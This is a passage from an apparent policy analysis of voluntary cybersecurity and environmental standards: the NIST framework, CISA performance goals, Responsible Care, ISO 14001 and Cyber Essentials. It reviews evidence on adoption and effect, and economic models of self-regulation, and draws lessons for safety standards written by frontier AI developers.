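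The cross-reference has no legal force. The 2021 memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and CISA noted in its draft that the memorandum gives no new power to make operators adopt the goals or report on them. Organisations assess themselves against the goals. When asked about audits, CISA said that the goals are voluntary and that it has no plans to conduct any.

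Only a separate act, such as a statute, order or contract, could make the goals binding. Governments have used such acts more to give weight to the CSF than to the CPGs.

President Trump made the framework compulsory for federal agencies in May 2017. The White House's *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Networks and Critical Infrastructure* (2017) required each agency head to report the risks the agency had decided to accept and submit a plan for implementing the framework. Homeland Security and the Office of Management and Budget then judged whether those choices were adequate for the government as a whole. The framework itself does not require outsiders to judge whether an organization has accepted too much risk. The President could order this without a new law because executive agencies answer to him, whereas private water companies do not.

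Some states instead reward companies for following the framework. The White House had already asked in 2013 for incentives to join a voluntary programme based on it. Under the safe harbour in Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a business sued after a data breach has a defence against claims that its security was inadequate if it had a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the state's list, which includes the CSF. When NIST revises the framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, and Connecticut passed a more limited one that year that protects such businesses only from punitive damages. Some lawmakers have since taken the same approach with AI standards.

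The Ohio law gives companies a reason to adopt the framework and keep records of how they applied it. However, the framework sets no threshold for passing, so a court must decide whether a company reasonably conformed to it. The law takes into account the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and its resources, which is fair to small businesses but makes the court's decision harder to predict. A list with numbers would give the court a firmer basis for deciding. The CPGs did not exist when Ohio wrote its list of accepted frameworks.

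Goals for particular sectors could gain more force, since some sectors have regulators. CISA's overview page, *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, lists goals for the chemical, energy, health care and information technology sectors, and guidance for water. Most are also voluntary, and they came out well after the memorandum's July 2022 deadline. The health department, for example, published its goals in January 2024.

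EPA tried to go further with water systems in March 2023, when it told states to assess cybersecurity during their routine inspections of public water systems and offered a checklist based on the CPGs. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, a federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and EPA withdrew it in October. Operators therefore have some grounds to worry that a voluntary text may become compulsory, though this attempt failed.

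### The pipeline directives

The government dealt with pipelines differently. Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel line on 7 May 2021, and petrol stations in the south-eastern United States ran short. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees the security of pipelines as well as airports, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines for the industry. By the end of the month it had issued a security directive, a compulsory order it can issue in an emergency without asking for public comment.

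The directive applied to the most critical pipelines. Operators had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and name a coordinator the government could reach at any time. They also had 30 days to compare their practices with TSA's voluntary guidelines and report the gaps. In July 2021 TSA issued a second directive requiring specific defences against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of each operator's network design.

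TSA's speed caused problems. Operators complained that some of the measures suited office computers better than the systems that control pipelines, and in July 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive around outcomes. Each operator now proposes its own plan for achieving them and must follow it once TSA approves it. TSA can inspect the company and impose penalties.

This arrangement lets companies differ about as much as the CSF does, but a company can fail to comply, because it must follow a plan that someone else has approved. Frontier AI developers also write their own safety policies, but usually without needing an outsider's approval.

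### How much the goals added to credibility

Of the four questions about credibility, the performance goals helped most with whether an organisation can fail to meet the text's requirements. The improvement was uneven because some goals contain a number, while others require only timely action.

The goals did less to help outsiders find out whether an organisation had met them. An organisation normally fills in CISA's worksheet for its own use, and a customer cannot see its password policy. Outsiders can check a few goals, such as the one on email security. To meet it, an organisation publishes an internet record telling other mail servers to reject messages that forge its address, and anyone can look that record up. Goals for frontier AI could include some items of this kind, such as publishing a test report before each release, although someone would still need to check the report's accuracy.

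The goals barely changed the consequences of falling short. CISA does not penalise organisations that ignore them, and Ohio's safe harbour rewards use of the CSF, not the goals. A customer or an insurer could still write the goals into a contract, and their wording makes this easier than the framework's does.

CISA's record of revising the goals is disappointing. In 2022 it aimed to update them every six to 12 months. The first update came after five months and mostly reordered the goals, and the next took another 33 months. In version 2.0 CISA changed the target to every 24 to 36 months. That may be often enough for passwords and backups, which change slowly, but frontier developers release new models every few months, so AI safety goals updated on that schedule would soon describe models no longer in use.

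## Surveys of use and measurements of effect

Most of the evidence on the CSF concerns conformance, and much of it comes from asking organisations whether they use it. Measuring effectiveness is harder because it requires estimating what would have happened to the same organisations without the standard. Some of the most careful attempts are studies of voluntary environmental schemes that began around 1990, which had many members and public pollution records.

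### Surveys of the framework

In 2016 Tenable, which sells security software, paid the market research firm Dimensional Research to survey IT and security workers in the United States. According to Tenable's *Trends in Security Framework Adoption*, 338 people answered, and 84% of their organisations used some security framework. Tenable's press release, *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption Linked to Higher Security Confidence* (2016), reports that 64% of respondents at organisations using the CSF had put some but not all of its recommended controls in place. That figure is hard to interpret, because a company that applied half of the CSF might be using it exactly as NIST intended.

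Tenable's press release led with the finding that users of the CSF were more confident about their security, but confidence is a poor substitute for a count of breaches. More than half of current and future users also thought that conforming fully would take a lot of investment. Both findings favor Tenable, which sells software to automate the work and advertises its CSF software in the same release.

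Tenable sponsored a second survey with the Center for Internet Security, which publishes its own list of controls. *Trends in Cybersecurity Frameworks and Foundational Controls* draws on 324 decision makers at companies with more than 100 employees. It concludes that progress with frameworks in general had stalled and that only the CSF had gained users. Tenable has also quoted the research firm Gartner, which reported in January 2016 that 30% of US enterprises used the CSF in 2015 and forecast that more than 50% would use it by 2020.

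The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes several of the agencies' own surveys in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). The follow-up notes to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) include a later survey of hospitals.

| Who asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, late 2019 | 100 small and medium-sized businesses in information technology | 63 used the CSF, alone or with other standards |
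| Energy Department | Some of the 145 experts it polled at 77 energy companies | 71% used the CSF, most of them together with the department's own model |
| Agriculture Department | Too few of about 350 representatives | No usable result |
| Transportation Department, 2021 | 857 responses from the transport sector | The department was still analysing them when GAO reported |
| Health Department, published 2023 | Hospitals that chose to respond | They had adopted 70.7% of the framework |

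These figures suggest that many organisations knew the framework and did something with it, but they are much weaker evidence about organisations that didn't answer. Suppose 1,000 businesses receive a questionnaire, 100 reply, and 63 of those use the framework. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 900 use it, to 96%, if they all do. People who have never heard of the CSF are probably less inclined to answer questions about it, so the true share is likely to be below 63%, but nobody can tell how far below. CISA's survey also had few respondents, with no more than 40 from any of the eight sectors it covered, each of which has thousands of businesses.

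### What "we use the framework" can mean

Even a survey that everybody answered could leave it unclear what respondents meant by "use". When NIST asked for early experiences with the CSF in August 2014, it listed several activities that might count, including taking part in a sector group's discussions of how to implement the framework, doing a first, high-level review of cyber risk management, and making the framework the organisation's guiding approach. NIST (2014) reported that Adam Sedgewick of NIST had seen some organisations use the CSF to start conversations and others use it to write detailed plans.

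Three electricity companies could all truthfully answer "yes" when a survey asks whether they use the framework, even if they have done very different amounts of work. One might have sent somebody to two sector meetings about it. The second might have spent an afternoon comparing its practices with the five functions and filed the result. The third might have written a Target Profile, found 30 gaps and spent two years closing them. An analyst would record 100% adoption, although the third company may be much safer than it was and the other two have probably changed very little.

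With a pass mark, surveyors could ask a question with a factual answer, such as whether an organization meets the CPGs' minimum password length, though respondents could still answer dishonestly. A percentage such as the hospitals' 70.7% only partly solves the problem, because somebody still has to decide when a hospital has achieved an outcome.

### What GAO found when it asked the agencies

Congress told GAO in 2014 to review the framework regularly. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reported that none of the nine federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had measured how far their sectors had implemented it, and that none of the 16 councils representing the sectors had a measure either. By 2020 two agencies had developed methods for measuring implementation. For that year's review GAO also interviewed 12 organisations, all of which used the framework at least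 partly and reported benefits, such as being better able to identify risks. Interviews with 12 selected users can show that some organisations find the framework useful, but not how many do.

In the 2022 review, GAO found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of the 16 sectors, taken first steps to do so in four and done nothing to measure it in nine. Agencies had identified improvements from using the framework in only two sectors. The headline of Insurance Journal's *Most Critical Infrastructure Sectors Haven’t Adopted NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2022) was wrong, because GAO had found that agencies did not know whether adoption was high or low in most sectors.

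The three successes were rather modest too. The Defense Department found that about 95% of its contracts, excluding those for ordinary commercial products, contained a clause requiring security measures that the department had matched to the framework. This figure does not show whether contractors complied, and the department's own inspector general had reported in 2019 that the department did not always track this. In the government sector, where the President had made the framework compulsory, officials reviewed the agencies' reports and judged 71 of 96 agencies to be at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted parts of the framework. In the water sector, EPA counted 146 adopters among the 264 utilities eligible for a free assessment.

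EPA's data on those 146 utilities come closest to measuring improvement. At the first assessment, the utilities reported carrying out 38% of the activities EPA had drawn from the framework. After two follow-up assessments, the figure was 50%, a rise of 12 percentage points, which GAO describes as a relative increase of about 32%. But these utilities had asked for help and received it. They might have improved just as much with help based on some other list, and EPA had no comparison group of similar utilities that went without help. The data also cover defences rather than successful attacks.

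By mid-2026 GAO had closed eight of the ten recommendations it made in 2020. GAO closes a recommendation when an agency has taken the steps GAO asked for, but those steps may not show how much improvement occurred. It closed the food and agriculture recommendation after officials concluded that the extent of any improvement was "unknown", because companies had little information and did not want to share it. It closed the Homeland Security recommendation after the department supplied data on the performance goals.

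The recommendations for energy and finance were still open. The Energy Department told GAO in April 2026 that it relied on qualitative and indirect indicators, but it had not sent supporting documents by June. The Treasury has said for years that it cannot compel banks to answer questions about the framework. Its officials also told GAO that financial companies focus on what their regulators require and were unlikely to implement the framework unless required to. A government that promises not to check compliance with a voluntary standard will probably have trouble finding out later whether anyone followed it.

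### Scans instead of questionnaires

CISA checks adoption of some of its performance goals without a survey, using a free service that scans organisations' internet-facing systems from outside for known flaws. For its adoption report, CISA (2025) analysed 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations enrolled in the service between August 2022 and August 2024.

The scans covered six of the nearly 40 goals that existed at the time. According to Cybersecurity Dive, these were fixing known flaws, keeping exploitable services off the internet, using strong encryption, limiting internet connections to industrial equipment, securing email, and publishing a file that tells outsiders where to report a flaw. CISA found improvement on all six. For flaws that attackers were known to exploit, both the time organisations took to fix them and the number of open cases fell by 50% for critical flaws and 25%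 for high-severity ones.

CISA's scans are better evidence of practice than any of the surveys, because a scanner finds an open port whatever the organisation believes about its security. But a scan from the internet cannot show whether a water company trains its staff, keeps backups or has rehearsed its response to an attack. CISA could measure only the goals visible from outside, and an organisation that did well on those may have neglected the rest.

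CISA also named four sectors, including health care and water, as those "most impacted by CPG adoption". The data don't support this causal claim. Every organisation in the sample had signed up for a service that finds flaws and reports them, so a hospital may have fixed a server because the scan found a flaw, without having read the goals. Software suppliers and insurers were also pressing for faster fixes in those years. In an earlier analysis, CISA followed a fixed group of nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022, so the average can't have improved because better-protected organisations joined later. But that analysis doesn't separate the effect of the goals from that of the scanning. One possible test would compare flaws that the goals cover with flaws that the scanner reports but the goals leave out.

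The scans also don't show whether attacks succeeded less often. The United States has no complete record of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. A 2022 law requires them to report substantial incidents within 72 hours, but the rule that would put it into effect was still under White House review in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that CISA, in a new strategy published in October 2026, promised an approach to measurement within 180 days. For now, there is little data on harm to show whether the CSF or the CPGs have reduced it, although there is a lot of data on practices.

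### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Even if good records of harm existed, comparing organisations that follow a standard with those that don't could be misleading, because organisations choose whether to join and the reasons for their choice may also affect how much harm they suffer. This problem, called selection bias, can be large enough to make a standard appear to have an effect when it has none.

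In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half are careful and have a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and half are careless and have a 20% chance. Careful companies are more inclined to join standards, so 80 of them join a new one, along with 20 careless companies. The standard has no effect on breaches. The 100 members can expect 8 breaches a year, 4 at careful companies and 4 at careless ones. The 100 non-members can expect 17, with 1 at careful companies and 16 at careless ones. The standard's promoters could therefore truthfully report that members have less than half as many breaches as non-members, even though the standard did not cause the difference.

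The bias can also make an effective standard look slightly harmful. Suppose instead that the standard halves every member's risk, but careless companies are more likely to join because they need the reputation it brings. If 80 careless and 20 careful companies join, their expected breaches are 8 and 0.5, a total of 8.5, while the non-members have 4 and 4, a total of 8.

Researchers try to separate the effect of joining from other differences between members and non-members by comparing how the two groups change over time, or by modelling the decision to join. Both methods help, but neither solves the problem completely. For example, a company may join in the same year that it appoints a better safety manager, which makes it hard to tell which of the two made the difference.

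### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is probably the best-known voluntary scheme that disappointed. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public did not distinguish much between chemical companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when its members fail to regulate themselves. Each company therefore benefits if the others behave well, and is tempted to leave the effort to them.

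The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, and all had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so.

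King and Lenox saw two dangers in this design. Poor performers might join to hide among better companies (adverse selection), and members might adopt the codes on paper but skip the expensive parts (moral hazard). Other scholars expected the programme to work anyway, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and companies would learn from one another at the association's many meetings.

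To find out, King and Lenox followed roughly 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants reported to a federal inventory. They controlled for plant size and type of production. Firms that polluted more were more likely to be members. Emissions fell across the industry, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

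The main weakness is that plants estimate and report their own releases. If members began reporting more thoroughly, their figures would look worse even as their conduct improved. Selection also remains possible, although comparing rates of improvement accounts for its simplest form, in which members started out dirtier.

In a later study that accounted for firms choosing to join, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. In another, they found that members' plants had considerably fewer accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and gets into the newspapers, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours, which may be why a programme without outside checks reduced accidents but not pollution. Such a programme can apparently reduce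 harms that its members already have strong reasons to avoid without reducing those that fall on other people.

In 2002 an industry representative responded to the criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since written, citing a federal government report, that the research played a direct part in improving Responsible Care. So the negative finding describes the programme in its first years.

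### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, first published in 1996, is an international standard for managing a facility's effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes management practices but sets no limits on pollution. A facility reviews its practices, writes and carries out a plan, assigns responsibilities, and has a procedure for correcting problems. Any facility can apply, even one with a bad record. Unlike Responsible Care, ISO 14001 depends on an outside auditor for most of its value. A facility may declare that it complies, but the International Organization for Standardization strongly encourages third-party certification, and certified facilities undergo further audits every year.

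In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act to see whether certified facilities spent less time violating government regulations than they would have without the standard. They accounted for each facility's earlier compliance record and modelled its decision to join and its later performance together. They found that joining improved compliance. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that members also pollute less on average.

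They argue that a standard works like a club. A member pays from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility to set up the system and have it audited, and gains a good reputation that it could not earn as cheaply alone. Some buyers cared about that reputation; Ford, for instance, required its suppliers to be certified. Audits make it harder for members to benefit from the reputation without following the standard.

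Potoski and Prakash call this a conjecture because they had no direct evidence of why the standard helped. The result itself also calls for caution, since statistical models of the decision to join rest on assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the data. Recorded compliance also depends partly on how strictly plants are inspected. The regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought well of ISO 14001, and if some of them inspected certified plants a little less strictly, those plants would have cleaner records without behaving any better. One official said that very few regulators would let a certified plant off altogether, so this probably does not explain the entire result.

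### Cyber Essentials

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, is closer in subject to the CSF. It requires five kinds of basic protection: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, control over user accounts and defences against malicious software. It is more exact than the American texts in at least one place, since it gives organisations 14 days to fix a serious known flaw, while CISA left the number of days blank. At the basic level, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside body marks it. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the systems. Certificates last a year, and some government contracts require them.

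In an early evaluation, researchers at Lancaster University took 200 known vulnerabilities and assessed whether the five protections would stop an attacker on the internet from using them against networks like those of small businesses. They found that the protections would stop or hinder the great majority. The study avoids selection bias because it compared the same networks with and without the protections. But the researchers assumed that companies apply the protections properly, and they looked at common attacks rather than skilled ones.

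The better-known figure is from 2024, ten years after the scheme began, when the government reported that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls made 92% fewer insurance claims. Claims are records of actual harm, so this figure is more interesting than a survey of confidence. However, it simply compares organisations with and without the controls, as in the example of the 200 companies. Only a small minority of British businesses hold a certificate, and those that do are likely to be more careful in other ways. In the example, selection alone produced a 53% gap even though the standard was useless. A 92% gap would require more extreme differences between companies, so the controls may well have caused part of it, and the Lancaster results make that more plausible. There is no good way to estimate how large that part is without figures for similar companies that applied and failed,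 or for the same companies before they joined.

### Audits, expulsion and buyers

These studies appear to show that outside audits explain why some schemes worked better than others. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King lists three features that the more successful schemes share. They use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, assess compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for writing new rules as circumstances change.

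Audits plausibly explain the different results, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Responsible Care and ISO 14001 differ not only in their audits but also in their industries, their dates and the way companies join. King and Lenox measured emissions, while Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the law. Comparing the two schemes therefore cannot show which difference mattered. An ideal test would use a single standard and audit a random selection of its members.

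Evidence on expulsion is even scarcer. The chemical association had the power to expel members but did not use it, so nobody could observe its effect. Antitrust law, which limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another, may be part of the reason. Schemes also rarely expel their worst members because, although the average member would look better, the scheme would have less influence on the companies that most need it. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension in voluntary environmental programmes between attracting many members and keeping the conditions strict.

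Buyers can put pressure on suppliers without expelling anyone, provided they check compliance. Ford, for example, could refuse to buy from a supplier that lost its certificate. A defence contractor that expects no one to check whether it complies with its security clause is in much the same position as a chemical company that fills in its own annual assessment.

### A dozen developers and rare disasters

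All the comparisons of members with non-members depended on large numbers of firms or facilities and on harms frequent enough to count. There were some 1,500 chemical firms and 3,700 regulated facilities. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers with published safety policies, and the severe harms those policies cover would be very rare if the safeguards worked at all.

Counting accidents would be a poor way to measure a standard's effect. Suppose twelve developers follow a standard for five years, or 60 company-years, without a disaster. If each company had a 5% chance of causing one every year, independently of the others, a record this clean would still occur about once in 22 tries. By the usual statistical convention, five such years would therefore rule out a risk much above 5% per company, but not a risk just below it. At 5% each, the chance that at least one of the twelve causes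 a disaster in the coming year is about 46%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% per company would take about 300 disaster-free company-years, or 25 years with twelve developers, and the models would have changed radically long before then.

A study of the standard's effect would lack a proper comparison group. If all the leading developers sign up, nobody is left to compare them with. If one stays out, it will differ from the others in so many ways that a comparison would provide little evidence of the standard's effect.

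The findings about incentives probably apply to frontier AI better than the statistical methods do. Developers, like chemical companies, share a reputation, and their worst accidents would mostly hurt other people. Responsible Care suggests that self-assessment is least reliable for harms of that kind. A small industry may find cooperation easier, according to a theory King and Lenox discuss, because a few large members may care enough about the common reputation to bear more than their share of the cost. It is also harder for one developer among twelve to go unnoticed. But expelling one of so few members would be awkward, since it would leave a large developer outside the rules.

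For AI, evaluators will mostly have to measure practices and near misses instead of disasters. They can check whether a company ran the tests it promised before a release, or count how often outside testers got past its safeguards. CISA's scans are a useful model because they do not rely on the company's own account. Near misses need more care, because the number a company reports depends on how closely it looks for them. A developer that monitors its models closely may report 40 incidents in a year while a less careful one reports three, and a standard based on those totals would encourage both to monitor less.

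## What economic models predict when developers help write the rules

Accident counts reveal little about an industry of a dozen companies, but economists can still use models to reason about what those companies would want from a standard. They assume what each party wants, what it knows and who moves first, and then work out what each would choose. A model can identify the conditions under which a developer would benefit from weakening a standard, though it can't prove that any developer did so.

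### What developers stand to gain and lose

Standards committees need developers because only the company that trained a model knows how it behaved before safeguards were added, or how long a thorough test takes. If a developer's engineer tells the committee that a proposed test would take six months, the other members may have no way of knowing whether three weeks would be enough. Developers also have a reason to hide cheaper ways to comply, because revealing them may lead to a stricter rule, which Puller (2006) calls the "ratchet" effect.

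Compliance costs give developers a reason to prefer a weaker standard. Delay may matter more than the expense of the tests, since a developer that spends two more months testing may release its model after a competitor's. Fear of legislation gives developers a reason to accept a stronger standard, because a modest one now may save them from a harsher statute later. Reputation is another reason, at least when customers care about safety and can tell which developers take it seriously.

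A recognised standard may protect a developer that followed it from liability, as Ohio's safe harbour protects businesses with a suitable cybersecurity programme, but a lawyer can also use a precise promise against a developer that broke it. A standard that sounds demanding but is hard to fail offers much of the protection at little risk. Finally, a developer has a reason to want a stricter standard if it would cost a competitor more than it costs the developer.

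### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that act voluntarily to forestall regulation. In the model, getting a law passed is costly for ordinary people, who have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut, and citizens then decide whether a law would add enough to justify campaigning for it. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the citizens and the campaign would cost them 30. If the companies offer improvements worth a little over 20, the law would add less than 30, so the citizens will not campaign.

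This outcome can benefit everyone, because nobody spends money on lobbying and citizens could still have campaigned if they disliked the offer. Maxwell and colleagues also treated larger membership in conservation groups as a sign of a stronger threat, and found that companies cut toxic releases more where membership was higher.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a study in the American Political Science Review, offers experimental evidence that voluntary schemes reduce demand for laws. Relatively modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured what people wanted after hearing about a programme, which is only indirect evidence of how a legislature would vote.

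An illustration with invented numbers shows how much stringency a threat might buy. Suppose developers jointly choose the stringency *s* of their standard, from 0 (nothing beyond what they already do) to 1. Meeting it costs them 100*s*², so each further step is more expensive than the last. A law would cost them 200, and it arrives with probability *p*(1 − *s*), where *p* is the chance of a law if they do nothing. They therefore minimise

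100*s*² + 200*p*(1 − *s*).

A small increase in stringency costs developers 200*s* per unit and saves them 200*p*, so they choose *s* = *p*. If the threat, *p*, is 50%, they choose a stringency of 0.5, and their expected cost falls from 100 to 75. If the threat is 10%, they choose 0.1 and save 1.

Suppose that accidents cost the rest of society 180(1 − *s*). The stringency that minimizes the sum of this harm and the cost of compliance is 0.9. The developers choose a much lower stringency because they don't count the harm to other people. They would choose 0.9 only if they thought a law was otherwise 90% likely.

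### When legislators see the text but not the practice

So far the legislators in the illustration have known how strictly developers actually behave. If legislators can see only the text of a standard, the developers' best plan is to write one with a stringency of 1 and ignore it, because the text costs them nothing and removes the threat completely.

The table adds one more assumption, that a law would force everyone to a stringency of 0.9 and so reduce the harm to 18.

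| Threat if developers do nothing | What developers do | Actual stringency | Chance of a law | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No standard | 0 | 50% | 99 |
| 50% | Write a standard and follow it | 0.5 | 25% | 72 |
| 50% | Write the strictest text and ignore it | 0 | 0% | 180 |
| 10% | No standard | 0 | 10% | 164 |
| 10% | Write a standard and follow it | 0.1 | 9% | 149 |
| 10% | Write the strictest text and ignore it | 0 | 0% | 180 |

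A voluntary standard makes a law less likely. It still does some good if developers follow it, but if they ignore it, it is worse than having no standard, and the damage is greatest when a law was otherwise likely.

The same numbers can also support a voluntary approach. Developers could reach 0.9 voluntarily for 81, while the law costs them 200 for the same result. If the extra 119 goes to paperwork and lawyers, the law is a wasteful way to get it, and society might even be better off with neither law nor standard. If most of it is fines and fees that the government can spend on something else, the law looks much better.

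Legislators may sometimes learn what developers actually do and react to that instead of the text of the standard. If the chance of this is *q* and the threat of legislation is *p*, developers choose an actual stringency of *p* multiplied by *q*. With a 50% threat and a 20% chance of discovery, stringency is 0.1, the same as a 10% threat would produce if legislators had full information. Under these assumptions, even a strong threat of legislation does little for safety if nobody can check compliance.

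DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) developed a more careful version for finance in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*. In their model, a customer invests money through an agent, and only the agent sees the result, so the agent could falsely report a bad one and keep the difference. Customers can keep agents honest with a large reward for success, or with a smaller reward backed by investigations. A self-regulatory organisation acts in its members' interests, so it investigates less than customers would like, which keeps rewards high. Customers therefore pay higher fees even if no agent cheats.

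The result changes when the government can also investigate. The government has a preferred rate of investigation and will make up any shortfall. Because its investigations are more expensive, the self-regulator does better by investigating at that rate itself. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that the threat of government investigation leads the self-regulator to enforce just enough to keep the government away. But a government that finds investigations expensive will prefer fewer of them, so its threat is weaker. If this reasoning applies to frontier AI, a public agency with its own skilled testers could improve what developers do voluntarily even if it seldom tested anything.

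The good result in this model depends on the government acting only after it sees how often the self-regulator actually investigates. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) assumes instead that the self-regulator announces a policy and the government can verify only afterwards whether it was carried out. Under that assumption, the good result disappears and the self-regulator leaves all the investigating to the government.

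The payoffs in van Koten's laboratory test show how this happens. If the self-regulator investigates at a high rate and the government doesn't investigate, the self-regulator earns 11 points and the government 13. But the self-regulator could earn 17 by quietly dropping to a low rate. The government, expecting this, would do better to investigate a little itself, but then the self-regulator would do better to stop altogether, and the government would have to investigate at the high rate. The self-regulator ends up with 8 points and the government with 6. In Prague, 216 people played this game or a variant of it for ten rounds, with partners choosing simultaneously. Typically fewer than half the pairs reached the predicted outcome in the first three rounds, but 75% to 85% did in the last few.

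The game leaves out some things that might help, such as a self-regulator's concern for its reputation, because van Koten matched players at random within small groups in each round. It also assumes that the government can take over. A government without the staff or access to test frontier AI models could distrust every announcement and still be unable to do the work itself, so nobody would do it. Van Koten's remedy is fairly light. Somebody verifies that the self-regulator does what it announced and penalises it if it doesn't. California's SB 53 applies a similar idea to individual developers.

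The threat of a law is also weaker when the law would take a while to pass. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) considers a polluter whose promise is not legally binding. If the polluter breaks it, the regulator can only ask the legislature for a law. The polluter keeps the promise only if doing so costs no more than the law would, including the cost of lobbying to soften it, after discounting for the delay. Suppose the law and the lobbying would cost 200 in two years, and the polluter values a cost two years away at only 30% of the same cost today. The threat is then equivalent to a cost of 60 now, so the polluter will keep an agreement that costs 50 but will sign and then break one that costs 80. Developers in a close race probably discount the future heavily, since they may think that the next two years will decide who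 survives.

Glachant finds that voluntary agreements with polluters never reach the level of pollution control that is best for society, but they sometimes do better than the law that would have passed without them, because the polluter also lobbies the legislature. A voluntary standard should therefore be compared with the law that would actually have passed, which may be much weaker than the one the law's supporters proposed.

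### Choosing who certifies

Developers may also be able to choose whose approval to seek. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models this choice in three stages. The sponsor of a product or technology picks a certifier, the certifier gives an opinion and may demand changes, and users decide whether to adopt. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the sponsor. A less sympathetic certifier is more likely to refuse, but its approval persuades more users.

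In the model, sponsors with more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. A famous developer with a popular product can persuade buyers with a lenient certifier's approval, while an unknown company may need approval from a tough one. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2007), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, compared the procedures of real organisations and found that those more favourable to sponsors required fewer concessions from them, which is consistent with the model. These organisations also tended to have better standards, so a lenient certifier is not in itself evidence of a bad product.

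That reassurance is weaker for safety. In Lerner and Tirole's model, sponsors need a credible certifier because users suffer if they adopt something poor. A bank that buys access to an AI model cares whether the model makes mistakes with the bank's accounts, but the people whom a biological attack would harm are mostly not customers. If buyers don't demand strict certification against such risks, sponsors have little reason to seek it, and reducing the number of certifiers would help only if the remaining ones were strict.

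A certificate may also weaken other forms of discipline. In a later model, presented in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), a self-regulator's investigations can displace the reputational penalties that customers impose on an agent, and can leave the customers worse off. Something similar might happen if corporate buyers stopped asking a developer about its incidents because it was certified.

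### Why committees slow down when money is at stake

A formal committee that needs broad agreement gives its most reluctant members a lot of power. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2000) models several companies negotiating with a regulator and finds a "toughest firm principle", in which the company most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome, so an enthusiastic company cannot make the agreement stricter on its own. The principle should apply less strongly to a committee that can outvote a dissenter, as the American National Standards Institute's rules allow.

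*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) models how commercial interests affect the speed of agreement. Each committee member has its own proposal, and all must agree on one. Proposals improve with time, so some delay is useful. Members wait too long only when winning brings private benefits, such as licence fees or avoiding a redesign, and it is also costly for the winner to compensate the losers.

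To test this, Simcoe used the public archives of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The main sample contains 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was changing from an academic network into a business. For each group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on its mailing list with commercial email addresses.

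Groups with more commercial participants might be slower because they had harder problems. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with reports published by the same groups. The reports go through the same review but carry no official endorsement, so companies have less reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average, and the reports took 595. The gap widened by 7.8 days for each percentage point increase in the commercial share. That share grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard. Other estimates ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

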